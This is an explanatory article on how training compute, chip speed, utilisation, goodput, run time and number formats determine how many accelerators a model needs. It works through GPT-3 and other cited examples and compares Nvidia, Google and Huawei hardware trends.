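# How faster accelerators and better training infrastructure change the number of devices a model needs

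## What decides how many devices a training run needs

An accelerator is a chip package built for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Developers train large AI models on hundreds or thousands of accelerators at once. The number depends on the model and on the hardware and software available. As chips get faster, hold more memory and spend less time idle, the same model needs fewer of them. The size of that decline matters to forecasters who expect training to change once it uses more than a certain number of chips, and to governments considering limits defined by the number of chips.

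Although a given model needs fewer devices over time, the largest runs of each period have used more. According to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by the research group Epoch AI, the first Transformer, the 2017 design from which today's language models descend, trained on 8 GPUs for 12 hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took around 16,000 GPUs and about two months. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, much faster than chips improved. Older models meanwhile became easier to repeat. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 one Microsoft data centre could complete 23 runs of that size in a month.

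### Basic terms

A device here means one accelerator. A node is one server, usually with 8 devices, and a data centre links many nodes through a network.

A model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts in small steps. Language models learn from text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each batch of tokens, the devices run a forward pass, in which the model predicts each next token, and a backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter to improve the predictions.

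A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of FLOP per second. Many writers use "FLOPs" for both, so the online textbook *How to Scale Your Model* always includes the "/s" for speeds.

### Estimating the compute

For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, a short rule gives the training compute C:

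C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6 by counting operations. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as many, adding another 4. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains that each parameter matrix requires two matrix multiplications in the backward pass, compared with one in the forward pass. One calculates how the error depends on the parameters, and the other calculates how it depends on the matrix's inputs, which is used to work out the changes to the preceding layer.

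OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 174.6 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports a total training compute of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model combines information from different tokens in the same text. For a model of typical proportions, attention increases the computation by a fraction of about T / 8W, where T is the length of the text in tokens and W is the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). For GPT-3, with texts of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, the increase is about 2%. In a model with a width of 8,000, attention would take as much computation as everything else once texts reached roughly 64,000 tokens, so the rule underestimates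 the computation needed to train on very long texts.

The rule also needs a correction for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. The usual practice is to count only the active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026) does in its estimates for current open models. Beam, which the AI company Reflection released in November 2026, has 501.3 billion parameters and activates 23.4 billion of them per token, so using the full count would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 21.

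After this first stage, called pretraining, many developers continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes another 6, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a multiplier of 8 in the simplest case. The number of devices can also differ between stages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 6,144 GPUs for pretraining and about 10,500 for reinforcement learning, where roughly four to five GPUs generated answers for every one that updated the model.

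### From compute to devices

Compute is also what the hardware delivers. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, writes it as the number of GPUs times the actual speed of each times the duration. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, splits the actual speed into a theoretical peak and an average utilisation. Rearranging for the number of devices, and separating out the time that failures waste, gives:

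devices = C / (peak throughput × utilisation × goodput × run time)

The developer settles C by choosing the size of the model and the amount of data. The other four quantities are in different hands.

**Peak throughput** is the most FLOP/s a device can perform in a given number format, meaning the number of bits used for each number. The chip maker determines the peak for each format, and the developer chooses the format. With 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's A100, the standard training chip of 2021, reaches 312 trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s), and each of the GB300s that trained Beam reaches 2,250 TFLOP/s.

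**Utilisation**, or MFU (model FLOPs utilisation), is the share of that peak which goes into the model's own arithmetic. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) calculates it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the FLOP each token requires, then dividing by the peak for the format in use. Devices fall short of 100% because they wait for data from their own memory or from other devices. Recalculating intermediate results to save memory keeps a device busy but does not raise its MFU. The developer's engineers have most of the control over utilisation, within limits set by the network and the design of the model. Results vary widely. ByteDance reached 55.2% with a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs, while Beam averaged 18% in pretraining.

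**Goodput** is the share of a run's time that makes lasting progress. When a device fails, the run stops and restarts from the last saved copy, losing the work done since. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) notes that Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days but kept its effective training time above 90%, while ByteDance reported 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Beam achieved 77%. Goodput depends on the reliability of the hardware and on how quickly the developer and the data centre's operator detect and repair faults.

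**Run time** is the developer's choice, but not a free one.

Beam is a good test of the formula because Reflection published every term. For 3.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP of compute and 21.9 days of pretraining, the formula gives about 5,660 devices, which is 8% below the actual 6,144. Beam's devices ran slowly for a while after each restart, and Reflection included that loss in MFU, which was 21% in steady running and 18% with the restarts included. Lowering goodput for the same slow periods would count the loss twice.

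An 8% error is smaller than average. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, compared estimates from parameters and tokens with estimates from hardware for 23 models and found that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission asks developers for a figure accurate to within 30%. The formula is therefore reliable for changes of twofold or tenfold, but not for differences of a few per cent.

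Even an observed device count depends on whether it includes spares. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less urgent work. At that ratio, a training run that uses 6,144 GPUs occupies 96 racks, which hold 6,912 GPUs in total.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to train GPT-3 in 30 days on A100s at 40% utilisation, with no time lost to failures.

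- Thirty days is 2.592 million seconds.
- One A100 delivers 312 × 0.40, or about 125 TFLOP/s.
- Over the whole run that device performs 3.235 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
- Dividing 3.14 × 10²³ by this number gives about 970 devices.

With a goodput of 90%, the run would need about 1,080 devices. The table shows how the 970-device figure changes when one factor doubles and the others stay the same.

| Change | Devices needed |
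|---|---|
| Twice the parameters | 1,940 |
| Twice the tokens | 1,940 |
| Twice the parameters and twice the tokens | 3,880 |
| Peak throughput from 312 to 624 TFLOP/s | 485 |
| Utilisation from 40% to 80% | 485 |
| Run time from 30 to 60 days | 485 |
| Goodput from 50% to 100% | from 1,940 to 970 |

The third row matters in practice because developers who enlarge a model usually train it on more data too. Utilisation and goodput cannot exceed 100%, so a developer already at 40% utilisation can gain at most a factor of 2.5 by raising it. The formula sets no such limit on the other factors, including peak throughput.

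*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) tested this case on real hardware, measuring 140 TFLOP/s per device with GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s and estimating 34 days for the full run. The 140 includes recalculated work, so it counts 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. Without that work, the speed is 105 TFLOP/s, an MFU of about 34%, and a 30-day run needs about 1,150 devices. According to the same paper, OpenAI's original run used roughly 10,000 GPUs, but that count cannot be compared with the 970 without knowing which chip it refers to and how long the run took.

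The table also treats the factors as independent, but adding devices can reduce the speed of each one. On 384, 768 and 1,536 A100s, the system would have trained GPT-3 in 84, 43 and 23 days. Perfect scaling would have given 42 and 21 days for the two larger groups, so the largest group would have used about 10% more total device time than the smallest. ZeRO-3, a rival method tested without splitting the model's calculations between devices, would have taken 74 days on either 768 or 1,536 devices, because doubling the number of devices halved the speed of each. In both tests the amount of text per training step stayed the same as devices were added, so each device had less to do between exchanges of data.

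### The memory condition

The devices must also have enough combined memory to hold the model and the working data that training keeps for each parameter. This sets a second minimum number of devices, which depends on each device's memory rather than its speed. The run needs the larger of the two minimums.

The time limit, rather than memory, determines how many A100s GPT-3 needs. A 30-day run takes 970, while memory requires no more than 96, since the Megatron-LM researchers spread one copy of the model over 96 devices with 80 gigabytes each. Memory could determine the number instead if the developer were willing to wait much longer. As Epoch AI points out, once a model and its training data structures fit, a developer can in principle use the same devices for longer.

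### Why run time has a limit

By the formula, a single A100 at 40% utilisation could do the arithmetic for training GPT-3 in about 80 years. Nobody would wait that long, because someone who started later with better chips and methods would finish first.

Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* calculates when a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline should start training. Starting later buys better hardware but leaves less time to train. If the work that a dollar buys per day grows at a continuous rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T does an amount of work proportional to e^(gS) × (T − S). That product is largest when T − S = 1/g, so the longest sensible run is the inverse of the rate of progress. Hardware progress alone gave 3.55 years in the original estimate. Adding progress in training methods cut this to 1.22 years.

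In a later update, Epoch AI assumed that each year better methods multiply the value of compute by 3 and hardware delivers 1.35 times as much compute per dollar. The rate g is then ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40 per year. Its inverse is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The calculation is simplified. Chips improve in jumps, when a new generation arrives, and a company can use its devices for other work when a run ends. The calculation also leaves out developers' desire to release a model early, which favours shorter runs. It is more convincing as an upper bound on run length than as an account of how companies plan, and it is consistent with the fact that runs rarely exceed six months. However, the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and on that trend it would reach the bound around May 2027, give or take a couple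 of years. After that, growth in compute would have to come from more devices or more work per device.

Extending GPT-3's training run from 30 days to 8.6 months lowers the number of A100s needed from 970 to about 110. Lengthening a one-month run can therefore reduce the device count by a factor of nine at most.

### Two kinds of threshold

A device-count threshold is a number of devices at which something is supposed to change. A technical threshold is a claim that training becomes different in kind beyond that number, and a legal threshold is the number at which duties or prohibitions begin under a rule or treaty proposal. The training compute that corresponds to either threshold changes whenever peak throughput, utilisation, goodput or run time changes.

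## How fast single accelerators have improved

As the peak throughput of accelerators has grown, a given model has needed fewer of them. Epoch AI tracks this growth in a public dataset of more than 180 accelerators, using speeds from the makers' datasheets. The dataset includes chips that trained notable models and others clearly built for machine learning. From this data, Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit performance has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. At that rate, a developer who repeated a training run one year later, with nothing else changed, would need about 26% fewer devices.

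Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) examined 47 accelerators common in machine learning between 2010 and 2023, and 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. The accelerators' speed with 32-bit numbers, the usual format in the earlier years, doubled every 2.3 years (uncertainty range 2.1 to 2.6). Ordinary GPUs improved at nearly the same rate but from a lower level, partly because AI researchers picked the most powerful chips available.

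### Six generations at one number format

Speeds are comparable only in the same number format, and even then datasheets can be misleading. Nvidia often advertises "sparse" speeds, which apply when the chip can skip two of every four numbers in a matrix because they are zero. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) point out in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* that sparsity raises the H100's listed speed from 989 to 1,979 TFLOP/s, and that nobody uses the sparse mode in practice.

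The table gives the dense 16-bit speeds of the chips' matrix units. The Rubin figure comes from Nvidia's specifications, which list the chip as available now. The last column repeats the earlier example of training GPT-3 in 30 days at 40% utilisation.

| Chip | Year | Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Devices for GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | about 125 | 2,420 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 970 |
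| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 306 |
| B200 | 2024 | about 2,200 | 138 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | about 2,500 | 121 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 76 |

From the V100 to Blackwell Ultra, speed rose 20-fold in a little over eight years, or about 44% a year. Reflection assumed a slightly lower 2,250 TFLOP/s for the Blackwell Ultra chips that trained Beam, which would make the gain 18-fold. Extending the series to Rubin gives a 32-fold gain, or about 45% a year.

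Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra in 16-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia projects a larger reduction in device counts. It projects that training a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in one month will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as GB200s, which are Blackwell chips from 2024. The GB200 has the same 16-bit speed as Blackwell Ultra, so faster 16-bit arithmetic explains only a factor of 1.6 in that fourfold reduction. The remaining factor of 2.5 must come from other improvements, such as shorter number formats, faster memory and faster links between chips.

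### Why published growth rates differ

Epoch AI's 36% trend covers its whole dataset, including modest cards such as Nvidia's L4 of 2023, which is no faster than the V100. The table's 44% covers only the best products of one company.

Part of the difference probably also comes from which circuits the figures describe. For many Nvidia chips, Epoch AI lists the speed of the ordinary arithmetic units in its general 16-bit series and the speed of the faster matrix units separately. The general series therefore gives the A100 78 TFLOP/s rather than the 312 its matrix units reach, and the H100 about 130 rather than 990. From the V100 to the H100, the ordinary units became about four times as fast and the matrix units eight times as fast.

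Performance per chip seems to have grown faster in the largest clusters. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) fitted a trend to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened between 2019 and early 2025. Performance per chip in these systems grew by a factor of 1.6 a year (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 1.7), compared with 1.38 for accelerators in general. They think this is probably because leading clusters use leading chips rather than average ones.

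That cannot be the whole explanation, because the leading chips in the table gained only 44% a year. The timing of upgrades may explain the rest. Over those six years, the main chip in large clusters changed from the V100 to the A100 and then to the H100, which multiplied speed by eight. Spread evenly from January 2019 to March 2025, that gain is about 40% a year. But the slope of a fitted line depends on when most of the V100 and H100 systems began operating. If those dates were four years apart, say 2020 and 2024, the same gain is 68% a year.

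Small differences in the annual rate lead to large differences in long forecasts. Over ten years, 36% compounds to a 22-fold gain, 44% to 38-fold and 60% to 110-fold. The 44% rate suits a developer who always buys Nvidia's newest chip, and the 36% rate suits the market as a whole. The 60% rate is the riskiest to extrapolate because it is based on two chip upgrades.

### Google's TPUs

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports the peak throughput of five generations of Google's training chips in BF16, a 16-bit format: 46 TFLOP/s in 2017, 123 in 2018, 275 in 2021, 459 in 2023 and 2,307 in 2025. That is a 50-fold gain in eight years, or 63% a year. Google also quotes a 100-fold gain, but that compares the first chip's 16-bit speed with the latest chip's 8-bit speed.

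Much of Google's faster growth came from catching up with Nvidia. Nvidia's V100 was 2.7 times as fast as the TPU v2 of the same year, whereas Ironwood is within 8% of Blackwell Ultra. TPU speed also grew unevenly, rising 2.7-fold in the first year, then only about 30% a year until the last two years, when it rose fivefold. A forecast based on the trend up to 2023 would have predicted less than half of Ironwood's actual speed.

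### Where the gains came from

**More transistors.** According to the hardware news site Wccftech, the V100 has 21.1 billion transistors, the A100 54.2 billion and the H100 80 billion. All three chips measure between 814 and 826 square millimetres, close to the largest area a manufacturing machine can print in one exposure. The whole increase therefore came from finer manufacturing processes. Nvidia says Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 16 times as many as the V100.

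Speed rose 32-fold over the same period, so chips now perform twice as much 16-bit arithmetic per transistor. The doubling came entirely with the H100, which delivers 12 TFLOP/s per billion transistors, compared with about 6 for the V100 and A100. Later generations have stayed between 10.5 and 12. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer chips, which use part of their circuitry for number formats shorter than 16 bits.

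**Matrix units.** A matrix unit multiplies small grids of numbers in one instruction, while an ordinary arithmetic unit handles individual numbers or short rows of them. Multiplying grids is most of the work in training. Nvidia introduced its matrix units, called Tensor Cores, with the V100. They raise the chip's 16-bit speed from 31 to 125 TFLOP/s.

Both companies have since enlarged the units. Patel and colleagues believe that Nvidia went from grids of 32 by 32 in the H100 to 64 by 64 in Blackwell, while Google went from 128 by 128 to 256 by 256. A larger unit reuses each number it reads more times and needs less control circuitry per operation. But it is harder for programmers to keep busy, and one manufacturing defect can disable more of the chip. Google added a spare row to Ironwood's matrix units to guard against such defects.

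Higher clock speeds have also made accelerators faster. The TPU v5p has the same number and size of matrix units as the TPU v4 but is 1.7 times as fast, so it must perform more cycles per second.

Blackwell, Rubin and Ironwood each combine two compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, in one larger package. The second die doubles the device's speed without any improvement in the silicon itself.

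Nvidia's maximum power per GPU rose from 700 watts for Hopper, the H100's generation, to 1,200 for Blackwell and 1,400 for Blackwell Ultra. Patel and colleagues estimated 1,800 for Rubin. From the H100 to Blackwell Ultra, speed rose 2.5-fold and maximum power doubled, so speed per watt rose by about 26%. Training GPT-3 in 30 days takes 306 H100s with a combined maximum power of 214 kilowatts, or 121 Blackwell Ultras with 170 kilowatts. Using Blackwell Ultras therefore cuts the number of devices by 60% but maximum power by only 21%.

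Google achieved a larger gain in speed per watt over a longer period. Between the TPU v2 and Ironwood, the rated power of its largest TPU system rose 123-fold while the number of chips rose 36-fold, so power per chip increased about 3.4-fold. BF16 speed per chip rose 50-fold, so speed per watt rose roughly 15-fold.

Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a talk by the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, attributes the gains differently. It breaks a 1,000-fold increase over ten years in the speed of running trained models into factors of 16 from shorter number formats, 12.5 from complex instructions such as matrix operations, 2.5 from better manufacturing processes, and 2 from sparsity. Later slides, which the US National Academies published, put the total at 5,000-fold over twelve years, with factors of 32 from formats, 3 from process, and 2 from larger die area. Without formats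 and sparsity, the gain is 12.5 × 3 × 2, or 75-fold. That is 43% a year, almost the same as the rate in the fixed-format table.

A factor of 3 from process improvements looks small beside the 16-fold increase in transistors since the V100 alone. Both figures can be right because a larger matrix unit uses more transistors, so the resulting speedup can be credited either to the design or to the process that made room for them.

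### What counts as one device

Software treats a two-die package as a single GPU. In Blackwell Ultra, the two dies share one memory and are joined by a link of 10 terabytes per second. So it is reasonable to count the package as one device, but doing so overstates how fast the silicon has improved.

| Chip | Compute dies | Speed per package (TFLOP/s) | Speed per die (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
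| H100 | 1 | 990 | 990 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Rubin | 2 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

In the three years between the H100 and Blackwell Ultra, speed per package rose 2.5-fold, but speed per die rose only 26%. From the V100 to Rubin, the yearly gain is about 45% per package and 35% per die.

Nvidia has twice changed how it counts the GPUs in a rack. It named its Blackwell rack NVL72 after the 72 packages inside. In March 2025 it announced the Rubin rack, which also holds 72 packages, as NVL144, after the number of dies. By January 2026 it had returned to NVL72, as CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports. A company director said the change was for consistency with Blackwell. Patel and colleagues joked that if each die counts as a GPU, AMD could claim 64 GPUs for a server with eight MI300X packages, since each package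 contains eight compute dies.

Sales figures have the same ambiguity. According to Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025), the four largest cloud companies bought 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024 and had already bought 1.8 million Blackwell packages, containing 3.6 million dies, by March 2025. Purchases rose by 38% if we count packages and 177% if we count dies. The total dense 16-bit throughput purchased roughly tripled, if every package was a B200.

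### Differences between makers

The number of devices a model needs also depends on who makes them. Among chips that Epoch AI dates to 2024, dense 16-bit speeds range from 180 TFLOP/s for Meta's MTIA v2 to 2,500 for Nvidia's GB200. Amazon's Trainium2 (670), Microsoft's Maia 100 (800), Google's TPU v6e (920), AMD's MI325X (1,300) and Intel's Gaudi 3 (1,700) fall in between. Nvidia's own chips vary just as widely. Its H20, released in November 2023, reaches about 150 TFLOP/s, less than half the speed of the A100 from 2020.

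Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, have stayed slower by a nearly constant ratio. The Ascend 910B of 2022 reaches 380 TFLOP/s, and Nvidia's H100 of the same year is 2.6 times as fast. The Ascend 920, which Epoch AI dates to October 2025, reaches 900 TFLOP/s, and Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra is 2.8 times as fast. Huawei is about three years behind, since the Ascend 920 is slightly slower than the 2022 H100. Training GPT-3 in 30 days would take about 340 Ascend 920s or 121 Blackwell Ultras at equal utilisation. These figures use datasheet speeds, and differences in software or networking could change the ratio in either direction.

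### Whether the trend can last

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* projects that GPU speeds will plateau between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 TFLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. The projection uses a model that relates the speed of 1,948 GPUs to their features, in which transistor size and the number of processing cores explain almost all the progress. The model extends both trends until they reach physical limits. Transistors stop shrinking at roughly the size of a silicon atom, around 0.7 nanometres, with a median date of 2030. Designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, until they can't reduce that number any further, with a median date of 2033.

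Current chips are already inside that range. Nvidia lists Rubin at 130 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, and AMD's MI300X reaches about 160, which leaves at most a six- to eightfold gain. But the model excludes matrix units, which provided much of the growth in training speed, and does not consider stacking circuits in layers, so it is a better guide to when miniaturisation will end than to when training chips will stop getting faster. It is less cautious in assuming that transistors keep shrinking at their past rate until they reach the limit, and in accounting for heat only indirectly.

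Recent chips show how strongly speed depends on the manufacturing process. The H100 and Blackwell Ultra use versions of the same 4-nanometre process, and speed per die hardly improved between them. Rubin moved to 3 nanometres, and speed per die rose by 60%. But the new process helped only part of the chip, because the circuits for on-chip memory barely shrank. Google had the same problem with its TPUs, whose main on-chip memory grew only fourfold while their speed grew 50-fold.

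In 2019, Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff made a related argument, which they called the "accelerator wall". Designing a chip for one task brings large gains at first, but after a couple of generations most further gains come from better transistors, so specialised chips stop improving if transistors do. Jouppi and colleagues respond that TPUs have overcome this wall, citing a 3,600-fold increase in the speed of Google's largest TPU system. Most of that increase has little to do with chip design, since a factor of 36 comes from using more chips and a factor of two from switching to 8-bit numbers. The remaining factor of 50 includes the effects of a finer process, a second die and more than three times the power per chip. Nvidia's chips fit the accelerator wall better, because their 16-bit speed per transistor has not improved since the H100.

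Nvidia no longer relies on smaller transistors to make its chips faster. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law*, named after a popular label for the rapid growth in the chips' speed, describes each generation as needing newly invented techniques. Sceptics expected such techniques to run out. The chip executive Steve Roddy said this could happen within a decade, in a 2020 article discussed by the newsletter The Chip Letter. Six years later, Rubin is 13 times as fast as the A100 of 2020, though part of the gain comes from larger packages and higher power.

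Electricity may become the tighter limit. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading cluster of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors, and consider power a more serious obstacle than chip production or cost. In their data, speed per watt improved 1.34-fold a year, while speed per chip improved 1.6-fold. A developer with a fixed power supply can increase its total computing speed only as fast as speed per watt improves.

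Makers can still raise speed per device without better transistors by putting more silicon in each package. Nvidia's March 2025 plan for Rubin Ultra put four compute dies in each package to double Rubin's speed. If miniaturisation stalls and packages keep growing, training a given model will take fewer and fewer devices but no less silicon or electricity.

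## How shorter number formats raise the speed of the same chip

The chip speeds compared so far are mostly for 16-bit numbers. The same chips work several times faster on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, so a developer who trains in a shorter format needs fewer devices. The reduction is smaller than datasheet speeds suggest, because part of every run stays in longer formats.

### Range and precision

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign. The exponent bits set the scale, so a longer exponent widens the range between the smallest and largest values. The mantissa bits hold the digits, so a longer mantissa narrows the gaps between neighbouring values.

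| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Next value above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0000001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.008 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1.001 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 1.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 1.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

The two 16-bit formats divide their bits differently. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its Transformer Engine software explains that BF16 has the same range as FP32, which makes it easy to convert between them. FP16 has finer steps but a narrow range, so very small gradients (the numbers that determine how training changes each parameter) can become zero. To avoid this, developers who use FP16 multiply the model's error by a large constant before the backward pass and divide the gradients by the same constant afterwards.

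FP4 has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

### The speed gain at each step

Halving the bits in each number halves the data moved per number between memory and arithmetic units. As Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, it also raises arithmetic speed on chips whose matrix units support the shorter format. The wires that carry one 16-bit number can carry two 8-bit numbers, and multiplying shorter numbers takes smaller circuits. According to a presentation by Nvidia (2024), one processor block on a Blackwell chip can multiply and add 4,096 pairs of 16-bit numbers, 8,192 pairs of 8-bit numbers or 16,384 pairs of 4-bit numbers in each clock cycle.

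Nvidia has added shorter formats to its matrix units over several generations. The V100 introduced FP16, the A100 added BF16, the H100 added FP8, and Blackwell added NVFP4, Nvidia's own 4-bit format. The table gives dense speeds in TFLOP/s.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | – | – |
| H100 | 990 | 1,980 | – |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
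| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

The speedup from going from 32 to 16 bits is harder to isolate, because full FP32 arithmetic runs on a chip's slower ordinary units. Rubin is 31 times as fast in BF16 as in FP32, mostly because BF16 runs on its matrix units. According to Nvidia, those units also run TF32, a shortened version of FP32, at 2,000 TFLOP/s, half the BF16 speed.

Halving the number of bits in a format usually doubles a chip's speed, but the gain can be larger. Blackwell Ultra is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, and Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16. A chip maker can speed up one format by giving it more circuitry, often leaving less for others. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, 64-bit speed, which matters for scientific simulation, fell from 40 TFLOP/s in the B200 to 1.39 TFLOP/s in Blackwell Ultra.

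Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 in both FP8 and FP4. This speedup would explain most of the fourfold cut in device count that Nvidia projects for Rubin if most of the training arithmetic uses one of those formats. Nvidia does not state which format it assumed.

### Why training tolerates the rounding

Each training step uses a small sample of the text, so its gradients are already noisy estimates. Small rounding errors in random directions mostly average out over many steps. Errors that always go in the same direction, or that turn small numbers into zero, accumulate and do more harm. Mixed-precision training avoids these harmful errors by using short formats for some operations and longer ones for the rest.

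Matrix multiplications run in the short format, but the parameters stay in FP32 so that small updates aren't lost to rounding. Suppose a parameter equals 1 and the next update is 0.001. In BF16 the next value above 1 is 1.008, so the result rounds back to 1, and the parameter never changes however many such updates follow. Training software therefore applies updates to an FP32 master copy and makes a short-format copy of it for the multiplications.

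Sums also need more bits than the numbers that go into them. Each result of a matrix multiplication is the sum of thousands of products, so matrix units multiply short numbers but add the products in a longer format, usually FP32.

Formats of 8 bits or fewer also need scaling factors to fit numbers into their narrow range. In FP4, software divides the numbers into small blocks and scales each block so that its largest number becomes 6. If that number is 0.03, the scale is 0.03 / 6, or 0.005. Another number in the block, 0.011, becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2 and converts back to 0.010. But if the block also contains an outlier of 0.3, the scale rises to 0.05, and 0.011 becomes 0.22, which rounds to zero.

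Smaller blocks limit the error from outliers but require more scales. MXFP4, an open industry standard, uses blocks of 32 numbers and restricts scales to powers of two. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and more precise 8-bit scales, plus one scale for the whole matrix. Its block scales add half a bit per number, so each number takes 4.5 bits and NVFP4 reduces data 3.6-fold compared with BF16, rather than fourfold.

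### DeepSeek-V3 and 8-bit training

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 in FP8. Nvidia's software had supported FP8 training for some time, but according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no earlier open-source large model had used it.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek ran the matrix multiplications of both the forward and backward passes in FP8. It used one scale for every 128 activations (the intermediate results that pass between layers) and one for every 128 × 128 block of parameters. This fine scaling let it use E4M3, the more precise FP8 layout, throughout, whereas earlier methods used E5M2 in the backward pass for its wider range. It kept BF16 or FP32 for the most sensitive parts, including attention, normalisation, the first and last layers, and the step that assigns tokens to experts.

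DeepSeek also had to work around a weakness in its H800 GPUs, a version of the H100. Their matrix units kept only about 14 bits when adding FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek's code therefore moved the partial sum to the chip's ordinary FP32 units after every 128 products.

To test the method, DeepSeek trained models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 0.25% of a BF16 baseline, a difference DeepSeek considers within normal random variation. DeepSeek did not repeat the full V3 run in BF16, so the direct evidence comes from these smaller models.

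*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), in a version revised after DeepSeek-V3 appeared, argues that the need for custom code suggests earlier FP8 methods were too unstable to save money. It calls for rigorous comparisons with BF16 beyond familiar models and settings. Nvidia's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* partly provides these, testing two 8-billion-parameter designs on two datasets with a trillion tokens per run. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, every FP8 and FP4 version scored within one point of its BF16 counterpart. However, both designs were conventional dense models, so the results provide little evidence about unusual ones.

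### Training in 4 bits

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports the longest 4-bit training run documented at the time. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher by the end.

Scores on most tests were close. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was slightly ahead in mathematics (86.9 against 86.2) but behind in coding (56.7 against 59.5). Nvidia suspects that noise in the tests caused the coding gap, though the 4-bit model scored lower on both coding tests.

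The method adds four techniques to block scaling:

- About 16% of the linear layers, which multiply their inputs by a matrix of parameters, stay in BF16. Most of them are near the end of the model.
- A Hadamard transform spreads each outlier across a group of numbers before rounding. The software transforms both inputs to a multiplication, so the effect cancels out in the result.
- Each 16 × 16 block of parameters shares one scale, so the forward and backward passes use the same rounded values even though they read the matrix in different directions.
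- Stochastic rounding makes the rounding of gradients random. A value of 2.2 becomes 2 with 80% probability and 3 with 20%, so the average remains 2.2.

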